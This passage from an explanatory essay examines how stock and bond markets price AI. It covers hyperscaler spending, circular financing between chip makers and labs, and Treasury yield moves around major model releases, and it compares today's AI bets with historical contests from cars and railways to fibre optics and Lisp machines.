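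The evidence supports Stanzl's point about cash flow better than the simpler claim about restraint. Meta's and Amazon's shares also fell after their October results, and both companies had negative free cash flow. Herrera connects Meta's fall to its spending and cash flow. But Chittum reports that Amazon also missed forecasts for revenue, profit and advertising, so its fall of roughly 7 percent in late trading, like Alphabet's, has more than one possible cause. Four companies and two quarters are too few to separate the causes. Higher Treasury yields may also have pushed share prices down by making it costlier to borrow for data centres.

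### Apple and other companies that held back

The other evidence that investors reward restraint is Apple's brief $5 trillion valuation in July, which Joshi attributes to the company's low spending. But Apple's value depends mostly on phones and the services it sells to their owners, so strong phone sales would have raised its share price whatever investors thought about data centres.

Investors seem to have been guessing whom AI will help or hurt, more than favouring companies that spend little. ServiceNow and IBM, which also don't build giant data centres, did not do well. IBM's shares fell 25 percent in a single day in July because, Joshi writes, customers had put off buying software so they could secure AI infrastructure before prices rose. Companies that sell to the data-centre builders did better. On the day of Alphabet's fall, shares in KLA, which makes equipment for chip factories,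 rose 5.5 percent on strong profits.

Investors also don't have to choose between Apple and the companies spending heavily on AI. If models become cheap and interchangeable, Apple can buy them for little while Amazon earns money from running them. An investor can own both companies because she expects both to profit in this way, or because she has no idea which one is right.

### Owning every rival

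Millions of people do own both, usually through *index funds*, which hold every company in an index in proportion to its market value. On 29 October Alphabet's shares fell by an eighth, but the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell only 0.3 percent. Associated Press' *Alphabet's stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) reports that four out of five companies in the index rose. An index investor has bet that large companies as a group, weighted heavily towards AI, will do well, and doesn't need to care whether Google or OpenAI answers people's questions.

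When savers put new money into an index fund, the fund buys Alphabet and Microsoft at market prices, without judging which company has the better plan. The relative prices of rivals therefore depend on a smaller group of investors who choose between them. That group may still be large enough to price the companies well, but far fewer people have judged a company's strategy than the amount invested in it would suggest.

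Investors who own shares in every rival should also dislike the race. In the earlier example, five companies each spend 20 to compete for a prize of 100. Someone who owned all five would want only one to enter, because the total profit would then be 80 instead of zero. Economists disagree about whether this kind of *common ownership* makes companies compete less. There is little sign of this in AI so far, since the hyperscalers have many of the same shareholders but have raised their budgets at the same time. Founders with special voting rights, such as Mark Zuckerberg, can also ignore those shareholders.

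### Suppliers that invest in their customers

A supplier's investment in a customer is harder to interpret than an ordinary investor's. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on chips that cost the chip maker $4 billion to make. If the chip maker could not have sold those chips to anyone else, it breaks even as long as its stake is worth $4 billion. If chips are scarce, it gives up a $10 billion sale to another customer, so the stake must be worth $10 billion. Nvidia's investments during the 2026 chip shortage are therefore better evidence of its faith in the labs than the same investments would be in a glut.

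The same money can also raise two valuations at once. The funding round sets a higher price for the lab, and the chip maker reports 6 more in profit. If investors value the chip maker at 25 times its profit and expect such sales to continue, its market value rises by 150. Wang and Chen list this kind of circular financing among the weak points in private AI valuations.

Joshi reports that Google has arranged $200 billion of financing with Broadcom, Apollo, Blackstone and Morgan Stanley for Anthropic's chips and data centres, and that Nvidia is working with Wall Street firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Such deals are more informative than a supplier's investment of its own money because outside lenders take on part of the risk, unless the supplier has promised to cover their losses. Google is also Anthropic's shareholder, landlord and competitor. It can gain from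 the arrangement even if it doubts that Anthropic is worth its market price.

Through these stakes, one company's valuation also affects another's profits. When Anthropic's valuation jumped to $900 billion, Microsoft made an unrealised gain of $3.2 billion, which helped it to beat the profit forecasts in July. In October Alphabet's stake in SpaceX reduced its profits through a paper loss of $8.7 billion. An investor who bought Microsoft in July because of its profits was relying in part on what a few private investors had agreed to pay for Anthropic.

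## What bond yields say about expectations of transformative AI

The price of an AI company's shares depends on its rivals, its suppliers and its stakes in other companies, but a government bond pays a fixed sum whichever AI company wins. If news about AI changes what investors will pay for that sum, they have probably changed their expectations for the whole economy, or at least for their own prospects in it.

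A bond's *yield* is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding it to the end. A government bond that pays $100 in ten years and costs $82.03 today yields 2 percent. If buyers bid the price up to $82.84, the yield falls to 1.9 percent, a drop of ten *basis points* (hundredths of a percentage point). The *real* yield is the yield after inflation. The American government sells ordinary bonds, called Treasuries, and inflation-protected ones, called TIPS. Payments on TIPS rise with consumer prices, so their yields directly measure real yields.

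### Why share prices are harder to interpret

*Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives four reasons to prefer bonds to stocks for this purpose. First, shares would be worth nothing if AI killed everyone, so their prices can't reflect investors' fear of extinction. Second, governments might take the profits from transformative AI. Third, the winning company might be private and therefore missing from stock indexes, though this problem has shrunk a little since Anthropic listed. Fourth, AI could raise both profits and interest rates, and the effects on share prices could cancel out. For example, a company that earns $10 a year forever is worth $200 if investors require a 5 percent return. If AI doubles its profits and investors require 10 percent, it is still worth $200.

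High prices for AI shares may even reflect investors' fear of AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote from a human outline, models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against losing their livelihoods to AI. In the model, a 1 percent yearly chance of such a loss makes the price-to-dividend ratio of AI shares roughly double that of other shares.

### The formula for the real interest rate

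In the standard model, the real interest rate on a safe loan is

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg* − ½*γ*²*σ*².

Here *ρ* is impatience, or how much people prefer to consume this year rather than next, *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is expected yearly growth in consumption, and *σ* measures how uncertain that growth is. The last variable, *γ*, is risk aversion, which also determines how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If *γ* is 2, someone whose consumption doubles values an extra dollar a quarter as much as before.

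People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them a higher interest rate. Extinction risk also discourages saving, because there may be nobody left to collect the money. Uncertainty lowers the rate, because people save more in case things go badly.

The table uses a risk aversion of 2 and impatience of 1 percent. Each row after the first changes one belief.

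| Belief | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Growth of 2 percent, give or take 2 points, and no risk of extinction | 4.9% |
| Growth of 3 percent instead | 6.9% |
| A 1 percent yearly risk of extinction | 5.9% |
| Growth of 2 percent, give or take 10 points | 3.0% |

In this formula, each additional percentage point of expected growth raises the safe rate by two points, but a large enough increase in uncertainty can cancel that. The formula is a better guide to changes than to levels, since its 4.9 percent is far above the 1.6 percent real yield on 30-year American bonds at the end of 2022. The rare productivity booms that Wachter and Wachter model would increase both expected growth, which raises the safe rate in this formula, and uncertainty about growth, which lowers it.

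### Why low rates might mean that investors expect neither boom nor doom

In January 2023, Chow and colleagues pointed out that expecting either rapid growth or extinction should raise real interest rates. They defined rapid growth as 30 percent a year. With a risk aversion of 1 and impatience of 1 percent, investors certain of such growth would require a real rate of 31 percent.

Because the timing of AI is uncertain, they also tried a less extreme forecast, based on work by Ajeya Cotra. It gave transformative AI a 2 percent chance of arriving in each year until 2030, rising later to 4 percent, and they assumed a 15 percent chance that it would kill everyone when it came. Under these assumptions, the 30-year real interest rate was 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent with no prospect of transformative AI. A 50 percent chance of its arrival by 2032 would have added 6.5 percentage points.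 They concluded that investors either thought transformative AI unlikely for decades or were badly mistaken. However, yields would reveal little about whether investors expected AI to go well or badly, because raising the chance of extinction on arrival from zero to 100 percent moved the rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent.

The argument assumes that higher expected growth raises interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, tested this with inflation-protected bonds and surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries, and found that real rates are higher when expected growth is higher. This supports the formula for ordinary growth, but their data include no growth rates close to 30 percent.

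The formula also assumes that extra money matters less to people as they get richer. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objects that AI could bring much better goods, so a dollar would buy more satisfaction later than now. Someone who expected a treatment in 2040 that added 30 healthy years would have a strong reason to save for it. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* replies that most investors who foresaw an AI boom would still expect extra money to matter less to them. If so, the objection weakens the inference from low rates but doesn't refute it. The formula could also fail if people care only about having more than their neighbours, because growth that made everyone equally richer would then give nobody a reason to save less.

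Another assumption is that investors trade on their beliefs about extinction. A reader of the essay on stock prices doubted this, because clients pay fund managers to pick good investments, not to work out whether the chance of doom is 1 percent or 10. Chow and colleagues had already argued in their original post that someone who sees an even chance of extinction next year should borrow until the interest rate reaches 100 percent, because she expects to repay only half of what she owes. In practice, few people can borrow large sums for decades based on an unusual forecast. Low yields are therefore weaker evidence about extinction than about growth, which investors can profit from predicting.

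Real yields have since risen, but AI may have raised them through current investment rather than expectations of transformative AI. Metrobank's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* quotes Barclays strategist Jonathan Hill, who thinks the rise is consistent with an AI investment boom that increases demand for capital. Heavy government borrowing has also pushed yields up. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that the years since 2020 are too few for the usual methods to establish whether the underlying real rate has risen, so they study daily movements in bond prices instead. This approach also suits studying the effects of AI news.

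### What happened to yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Around these dates, Treasury yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) also fell. Much of the fall came in the two or three weeks before a release, perhaps because outside experts had already tried some of the models.

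Andrews and Farboodi separated good news from bad using Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' forecasts. They used its question on when the first general AI system will appear, which Metaculus defines partly by conversation, robotics and tests of knowledge. The median date moved closer at the time of 17 releases and further away at the time of 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 good-news releases, and the changes around the other 13 were small enough to be chance.

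Bond yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi tested how often chance would produce such falls. In one test, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and counted how often yields moved as much. This assumes that labs choose their release dates independently, which is doubtful when they race each other. Andrews and Farboodi therefore ran a second test, in which they kept the real dates and shifted the yield record backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. The table shows how often chance would produce so large a change, after a correction for testing many maturities at once.

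| Releases | Test | Three weeks either side | Six weeks either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| 17 good-news releases | Random dates | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 17 good-news releases | Shifted yields | 3.0% | 12.0% |

(The test with shifted yields leaves out releases after early July 2025, because it needs 199 trading days of data after each one.)

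There is fairly strong evidence that yields fell in the weeks around good-news releases, but weaker evidence that they stayed down. Andrews and Farboodi also ranked the releases by how far the Metaculus date moved. The further it moved towards the present, the more yields tended to fall over the three-week windows, but that pattern disappeared over six weeks.

Leaving out any one release makes little difference to the result, even GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. With two or three carefully chosen dates removed, yields still fall around the good-news releases, though some of the results could then be due to chance. Long-term yields also fell more around those releases than around Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or big technology conferences. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares showed no clear pattern.

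Oddly, yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't really bad. Metaculus also asked whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040. The average forecast rose 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases and 0.5 points around the others. But that forecast had passed 95 percent by late 2023, so nearly all the evidence comes from the earliest releases.

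### What the simple model implies

Chow and colleagues would predict rising rather than falling yields if investors were becoming more confident of an AI boom. In the formula, the real rate can fall because investors expect less growth, think an extreme outcome is less likely, or become more uncertain. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that nobody needs savings, since a bond is useless in both cases.

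Andrews and Farboodi estimate that the average release lowered real rates by 0.098 percentage points for loans that start ten years from now. If investors have a risk aversion of 2, the drop implies that they cut either their forecast of annual growth by 0.049 points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Uncertainty about long-run growth seems to explain little of the drop. It builds up over time, so it should have lowered rates more for longer loans, but Andrews and Farboodi found no sign of that.

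According to another test, a lower chance of an extreme outcome can't be the whole explanation. If it were, a Treasury and a TIPS bond that pay out on the same day would rise in price by the same proportion. But long-term Treasuries gained more than TIPS, which suggests that investors also expected lower inflation.

The estimates look too large when added up. Over 30 releases, expected annual growth would have fallen by a total of 1.47 percentage points, most of the 1.8 percent that Chow and colleagues assume for an economy without transformative AI. The yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points, so investors must have started with a chance of at least 2.93 percent a year, or about 59 percent over 30 years. Yields at the end of 2022 were too low for investors to have plausibly believed that. Adding up the estimates may be the mistake, however, since news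 between releases could have pushed yields back up.

### Three ways that good news could lower yields

Bond yields can fall even when investors expect faster growth, if they expect the gains to go to other people. Suppose that most buyers of safe bonds live on wages, and that AI news makes them expect their own consumption to grow by 1 percent a year instead of 2. The safe rate then falls by two points, even if the economy speeds up. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca that models an economy of this kind. In the model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, while the safe rate falls almost to zero and the extra return on shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20. Chow and colleagues had considered unequal gains but thought them a minor problem, because the newly rich would have most of the money and would want to spend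 it. They and Maresca therefore disagree about whose saving sets the price of safe bonds.

The rich might instead save much of what they gain. If AI raises incomes by 100, lenders have 10 more to lend if the money goes to people who save a tenth of it, and 50 more if it goes to people who save half. Andrews and Farboodi cite a model by Ricardo Caballero in which an AI boom lowers interest rates in this way, and the lower rates then help fund more AI investment. In this scenario, nearly everyone could expect to consume more.

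A third possibility is that AI makes the government a safer borrower. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth raises American tax revenue much more than it raises spending. Using rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office, they find that when growth slows, mandatory spending falls by only about eight cents for each dollar of lost revenue. By their estimate, an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the government's debt and cut Treasury yields by about 70 basis points. In an earlier sample of 17 releases, ten-year yields fell by nine basis points over fifteen days, and little more than 0.01 percentage points of extra annual growth would be enough to produce that fall.

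This explanation requires a much smaller change in investors' beliefs than the simple model does, and in a more believable direction. But it assumes that Congress would keep the extra revenue, and Kung and colleagues note that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s. The price of insurance against an American default also did not clearly change around the releases. Investors may worry more about inflation, which that insurance doesn't cover, but yields also fell on TIPS, which protect their owners from inflation.

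### Open-weight releases

Nearly all the releases in these studies were of closed models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight models, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed. Long-term yields fell by about ten basis points around the closed releases and rose by about ten around the open ones. Across all 47, the effect was close to zero.

The two unequal-gains explanations can account for this pattern. If closed models send the profits to a few companies and their shareholders while open models spread the gains, good news about open models should make ordinary savers expect to be richer, which would raise rates. Open models might also lead more businesses to borrow to buy their own computers. The public-finance explanation fits less well, because a cheap open model should increase growth and tax revenue too. Under the simple model, the pattern would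 mean that open releases make investors expect either faster growth or a higher chance of an extreme outcome, but yields can't show whether investors expect extinction or abundance.

These findings are less certain than the contrast between plus ten and minus ten suggests. In some of Björkegren's tests, the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields, and the timing of the two kinds of release might differ for reasons unrelated to AI. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus date closer and those that pushed it away, contrary to Andrews and Farboodi's main result. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fell around good-news releases, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

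### What investors can be said to believe

In all of these explanations, investors treat a model release as news about the whole economy, whether about growth, survival, the division of income or the government's finances. If the falls are not a coincidence, people with enough money to move the Treasury market think AI could affect far more than the companies that make it. They may still think transformative AI is unlikely, because a move of ten basis points is a small fraction of the rise Chow and colleagues calculated for even a modest chance of it. The falls also don't show whether investors expect AI to speed up growth or slow it down.

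Yields are even less use for deciding which company has made the right bet. If AI adds one percentage point to everyone's growth, the formula raises the rate by two points whether the growth comes from Anthropic's agents, LeCun's world models or free copies of DeepSeek. A frontier lab with long compute contracts might thrive if the growth came from Anthropic's agents and go bankrupt if it came from free copies of DeepSeek. Comparing yields around each lab's releases would hardly help, because each of the four labs had only six to ten releases, often very close to another lab's. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and that November Google released Gemini 3 Pro the day after xAI released Grok 4.1.

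## Earlier technologies: how often rival bets failed

Bond yields can't show which AI company has made the right bet, but older technologies give some idea of how often such bets fail. If only one of three incompatible bets can pay off, at least two must fail, so a high failure rate among such bets is close to simple arithmetic. It is more useful to ask what failed in each case and whether the rivals were really incompatible.

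A bet on a technology can fail in several ways: the idea may not work well enough, the company may close, or investors may earn less than they would have elsewhere. Any of these can happen without the others. Railways worked very well but ruined many of their shareholders, and Sony prospered after its Betamax video recorder lost to VHS.

### Contests between designs

American companies made 4,192 cars in 1900, according to the census. Of these, 1,681 ran on steam, 1,575 on electricity and only 936 on petrol. Steam cars were powerful but took time to heat up and needed a lot of water. Electric cars started at once but couldn't go far from a charger. Petrol cars were noisy, and drivers had to start them with a crank until Cadillac introduced an electric starter in 1912. Petrol won mainly because it gave a long range and oil became cheap. By 1904 about six in seven new American cars ran on it.

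Most carmakers failed too, but few can have failed because they chose the wrong engine. Klepper (2001), in *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, followed every firm that sold cars to the American public between 1895 and 1966. Of the 725 entrants, 506 arrived in 1905 or later, after petrol cars had become dominant. The number of makers peaked at 272 in 1909 and fell to nine by 1941, although the market had grown strongly. According to 土井, in *米国自動車産業再編成と対外進出（1897－1933年）（4）*, petrol's dominance was one reason so many companies entered, and until the 1920s the average petrol-car maker lasted less than five years.

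Klepper's explanation is that research is worth more to a large firm. Suppose an improvement costs $100,000 to develop and saves $1 a car, and rivals all copy it after a year. A firm that sells a million cars that year saves $1 million, while a firm that sells 10,000 saves only $10,000 and has no reason to develop it. The large firm's lower costs help it grow, which makes the next improvement worth even more. Meanwhile, prices fall until small firms can't make money. Early entrants have an advantage because they have had longer to grow, but in Klepper's data early and late entrants closed at similar rates until they were about seven years old.

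Counting companies makes the industry look worse for investors than it may have been. *Scaling Production*, which disputes Klepper's account of why the industry settled in Detroit, objects that he relied mainly on firms' survival and left out how many cars each one made. In a count of companies, a workshop that sold 20 cars matters as much as Ford. Rosetta Couzens, whose brother helped run Ford, invested $100 in the company in 1903 and sold her stake for about $260,000 in 1919. If someone had put $100 into each of the 725 companies and lost everything on 724 of them, the Ford stake alone would have returned more than three times the total outlay. Nobody could have bought that exact portfolio, but the example shows that a 99 percent failure rate doesn't prove investing was a mistake.

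Sony launched its Betamax home video recorder in 1975, and JVC launched the incompatible VHS a year later. Early VHS tapes held two hours, enough for most films, while Betamax tapes held one. JVC also licensed VHS to many other manufacturers, which brought prices down and put more machines in homes. Video shops then stocked more VHS films, which gave buyers another reason to choose VHS. Betamax lost, and Sony itself began making VHS recorders in 1988. Sony still earned money from Betacam, a professional version of Betamax that was widely used in television studios.

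In solar power, choosing the winning technology did not protect companies either. Solyndra, a Californian start-up, made tubes coated with a thin film of light-absorbing material that contained no silicon. Avoiding silicon looked like an advantage in 2008, when a shortage pushed its price above $400 a kilogram. By the end of 2011 silicon cost about $30, Chinese factories were making ordinary panels very cheaply, and Solyndra was bankrupt. It had borrowed more than $500 million with the American government's backing. The same falling prices made Q-Cells and Suntech, two of the world's largest makers of silicon panels, insolvent in 2012 and 2013. First Solar, which uses a different thin film, survived and became the largest American panel maker.

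Argo AI, Cruise and Waymo all built self-driving cars with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Tesla relies on cameras, which are much cheaper. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive said profitable self-driving cars were still a long way off. A year later, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and California suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week by April 2025.

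Argo and Cruise had made much the same technical bet as Waymo, and they closed because their owners stopped funding them, not because of the dispute over sensors. Tesla began a small taxi service in Texas in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Waymo's success shows that cars with lidar can carry paying passengers, but it doesn't show that lidar is necessary.

### Britain's two railway booms

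Companies can also fail together because they all make the same bet. In 1845 Britain had about 2,400 miles of railway, which brought in £6 million a year. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, works out from investors' plans that they expected 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1851 and revenue of £60 million by 1850 or 1852. Parliament authorised 2,700 more miles in 1845 and another 4,538 in 1846. At the peak in 1847, private investors put £44 million into railways, almost as much as the national budget.

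Railway revenue grew by 14 percent a year from 1845, which was fast for most industries, and reached £15 million in 1852. Reaching £60 million by then would have taken growth of 39 percent a year. Charlotte Brontë's shares in one railway, first sold at £50, rose to £120 and then fell to £20 by the end of 1849. Investors kept building even as prices fell, because a line would earn nothing unless they finished it.

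The investors were right that Britain would want far more railways. Revenue was £109.4 million in 1905, and the network peaked at about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s, after most people who had bought shares in the 1840s had died.

Odlyzko thinks investors could have avoided the mistake with ordinary arithmetic. The revenue they needed was more than 10 percent of Britain's GDP and equal to the country's entire tax burden. Railway companies forecast demand by counting the traffic already on nearby roads and canals. That method had worked very well in the 1830s, but it didn't account for competition between railways, so several companies could each make a plausible forecast that relied on the same passengers.

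Investors had also learned the wrong lesson from a smaller railway boom in the 1830s. It had ended in a crash, but the lines it financed later did well, so the pessimists seemed to have sold too early. In *This time is different* (2010), Odlyzko describes that boom as wildly speculative but still profitable for investors. The second railway boom, in the same country and within about ten years, was a disaster. It was about twice the size of the first and began when railways were already a large industry.

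### Fibre-optic networks

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid fibre-optic cable across America because they believed internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, or growing by 700 to 1,500 percent a year. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko found that traffic had grown that fast only briefly, in 1995 and 1996, and had since roughly doubled each year.

Anyone could have checked the claim that traffic was doubling every three months. At that rate, it would have grown almost 17-million-fold from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. That would have been enough for each of 500 million users to watch reasonably good video day and night, but most had slow telephone modems that they used for less than an hour a day.

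The claim seems to have become exaggerated as people repeated it. Odlyzko (2010) pointed out on a network engineers' mailing list that an April 1998 US Commerce Department paper attributed to UUNet, a large network company, an estimate that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. In a later message, he explained that UUNet's managers had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network.

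A second mistake was to apply the internet's growth rate to all traffic. *Some Applications Of Bandwidth Estimation* (Odlyzko, 2003) gives the sizes and growth rates of the main types of American long-distance network at the end of 1997. The last column of the table shows how large each would be after four more years at the same rate.

| Type of network | Size at the end of 1997 (total = 100) | Yearly growth | Size at the end of 2001 |
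|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Private business lines and similar data networks | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

This predicts a fourfold increase, which is about what happened. Over the same period, companies laid enough cable to increase the miles of fibre fivefold, and better equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much data, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold.

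If internet traffic had doubled every four months, total demand would have grown about 412-fold, roughly enough to use the capacity the industry had. If traffic instead kept doubling every year, total demand would reach that level around the end of 2009, eight years late. For an investor who requires a return of 15 percent a year, a dollar that arrives eight years late is worth only 33 cents. The forecast correctly predicted that demand would grow, but it overestimated the speed by enough to bankrupt companies such as Global Crossing, which failed in January 2002.

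The waste was smaller than the 500-fold figure suggests. Laser Focus World's *an unsolved mystery* cites an estimate that only 10 percent of fibres carried traffic and that those used 10 percent of their channels, or about 1 percent of the potential total. But although owners had paid for much of the glass and digging in advance, they could add the expensive electronics at the ends of a cable in stages, as customers appeared.

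### An earlier bet on AI

In 1982 Japan's government started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason, translate and hold conversations. Its researchers expected to do this with logical rules running on purpose-built machines. The project spent about $400 million and built working parallel computers, but hardly anyone wanted to buy them. Ordinary computers were improving too quickly for the specialized machines to compete, and the rules couldn't capture much of what people know.

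American companies made a similar bet on hardware. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., both founded by people from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sold computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers then used. By about 1987, general-purpose workstations could run Lisp nearly as well and cost much less. Lisp Machines went bankrupt in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993.

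These two companies were fierce rivals, and both lost, which shows that incompatible bets can all fail. Neural networks, the approach that later succeeded, were out of favour for much of this period, and their 2012 breakthrough used chips designed for video games.

The cases so far show how often the three kinds of failure separate.

| Case | The technical idea | The companies | The investors |
|---|---|---|---|
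| Electric cars, around 1900 | Lost, then returned a century later | Nearly all closed or changed products | Mostly lost |
| Betamax | Lost in homes, lived on in studios | Sony prospered | Sony's shareholders lost a market but kept a good business |
| Thin-film solar | Kept a small share of the market | Solyndra closed, First Solar grew | Depended on the company |
| Self-driving cars with lidar | Works in several cities | Argo and Cruise's taxi service closed, Waymo operates | Ford, Volkswagen and General Motors lost billions |
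| British railways, 1840s | Worked | Many merged and kept running | Mostly did badly |
| Fibre-optic networks, around 2000 | Worked | Several large owners went bankrupt | Lost heavily |
| Lisp machines | The hardware became obsolete, the language survived | Closed | Lost |

### What larger samples show

Seven cases chosen because they are well known can't establish a failure rate. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch checked which of 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970 had led to a bubble in share prices, then tested their explanation on 30 more recent technologies. They found bubbles more likely when nobody knows how a technology will make money, when investors can buy shares in companies focused almost entirely on it, when people can tell a persuasive story about it, and when many inexperienced investors are in the market.

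Radio had all four. A share of RCA, the leading American radio company, cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. The share price, adjusted for dividends, didn't recover until the 1960s, when RCA made most of its profits from television. Insulin, which saved many children's lives, produced no speculation.

The book's clearest comparison is between Cleveland and London, where investors backed the same technology, the arc lamps of the American inventor Charles Brush. In Cleveland, a small circle of rich local businessmen funded the company, and its shares hardly traded. London investors could buy shares and pay for them two weeks later, so they could gamble with money they didn't have. London had a bubble in electric companies in the spring of 1882, and Cleveland did not. The lamps and the uncertainty about how to charge for light were much the same in both cities. Goldfarb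 and Kirsch warn against concluding much from one example, but it suggests that a bubble can be a better guide to who is able to invest than to the technology.

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018) found bubbles in the shares of companies behind 73 percent of 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000, counting any rapid rise and later fall as a bubble. Those shares still beat their benchmark between the start and the end of the bubble, and the companies usually sold new shares while prices were high. People who bought at the top lost money, but a bubble does not show that the innovation destroyed value.

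Prices can also rise and fall in this way when investors are rational. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Pástor and Veronesi (2009) model a new technology that companies first try on a small scale. Suppose investors expect a young company to pay 5 a year forever and require a return of 5 percent, so they value it at 100. Good news then raises the expected payment to 9, and the price to 180. As the technology spreads through the economy, the shares become riskier to own, because they will now do badly when everything else does. If investors then expect 10 a year but require a 10 percent return, the price falls back to 100, as it might after a bubble, even though the technology has succeeded.

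Pástor and Veronesi find the pattern their model predicts in American railway shares before the Civil War and in internet shares. Between 1997 and 2002, the sensitivity of the technology-heavy Nasdaq index to the wider market doubled. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) counts the model among the most successful explanations of the dot-com boom. The model fits British railways in the 1840s less well, because the technology was already proven by then and investors' main error was misjudging demand. Goldfarb and Kirsch object that rational models don't explain why bubbles are more likely when inexperienced investors arrive. But the model shows that a crash in AI shares would not prove that AI had failed.

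A steep rise in share prices does not make a crash certain. *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), by Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, examined 40 cases in which an American industry's shares had at least doubled in two years. In 21 of them, prices fell by 40 percent or more within the next two years. Wang and Chen cite the study as evidence that such rises predict more crashes but not necessarily lower average returns.

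### Which contests people remember

People tell the story of Betamax because it lost. A list of famous format wars would leave out contests in which both sides survived, so it would make rival bets look more incompatible than they usually are. Around 2000, for example, two groups of companies promoted rival recordable DVDs, DVD-R and DVD+R. Manufacturers soon made drives that accepted both, and the contest stopped mattering. Apple's and Google's phone systems also compete, and both have made a great deal of money.

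Goldfarb and Kirsch use racehorses to illustrate the general problem. Knowing that every champion ate oats doesn't help a trainer who doesn't know what the losers ate. This is why their sample includes innovations without bubbles. But their sample still came from a list of *major* innovations, which excludes ideas that came to nothing. The sample behind the other study's 73 percent has the same limit, and we can't tell from either one how often an untested method succeeds. Klepper's list has a milder version of the problem, since it excludes companies that never sold a car.

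Pástor and Veronesi point out that investors at the time couldn't know which technologies would succeed. Historians who study only the successful ones will find many price falls and may wrongly conclude that investors should have predicted the falls.

People can also remember more failures than there were. Most people guess that about 90 percent of dot-com companies failed. CIO Index's *Lessons of the Last Bubble* reports that 48 percent of a random sample of companies seeking venture capital in 1999 survived for five years. Of nearly 2,000 online marketplaces for businesses, 55 percent were still active two years after the Nasdaq reached its low in September 2002. *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) concludes that dot-com companies survived at least as often as companies in other new industries. Many of the companies that survived must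 still have disappointed their investors.

Whether an idea has failed also depends on when it is judged. Electric cars would have looked like a failure in 1920, but in 2024 people bought about 17 million of them, including plug-in hybrids, which was more than a fifth of all new cars. *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, in strategy+business, describes how the online grocer Webvan expanded too fast and went bankrupt in 2001, while FreshDirect slowly built a similar service in New York. The original investors rarely benefit when an idea returns. LeCun could be right about world models and still lose AMI's money if they take 30 years to work.

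### What carries over to AI

AI companies can change their technical approach more easily than Symbolics could. Symbolics built its machines around one programming language, while today's AI chips do arithmetic that many kinds of model need. A frontier lab could also try to adopt a rival's winning design, as Sony did with VHS. Judging by this history, hyperscalers have more reason to fear overbuilding than a better idea.

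The shakeout among carmakers is a closer parallel for the labs. Developing a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so Klepper's argument about research applies well. The argument also holds when rivals copy every improvement quickly, as they do in AI. This supports Amodei's expectation that only three or four labs will remain profitable. But Alphabet and Meta can cover a lab's losses with their advertising profits for years, which few early carmakers could have done, so a shakeout might take longer.

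Large revenue is only partly reassuring. AI companies already have paying customers on a scale that many dot-com companies never reached, but British railways also earned more than 1 percent of GDP in 1845. How much further revenue has to grow matters more. Railway investors needed it to grow tenfold in about six years. To keep its compute costs in proportion, Anthropic needs its revenue through 2030 to average about 2.7 times its recent rate, which is a much easier target. But the hyperscalers face a version of the railways' forecasting problem, because several are counting on the same few labs as customers.

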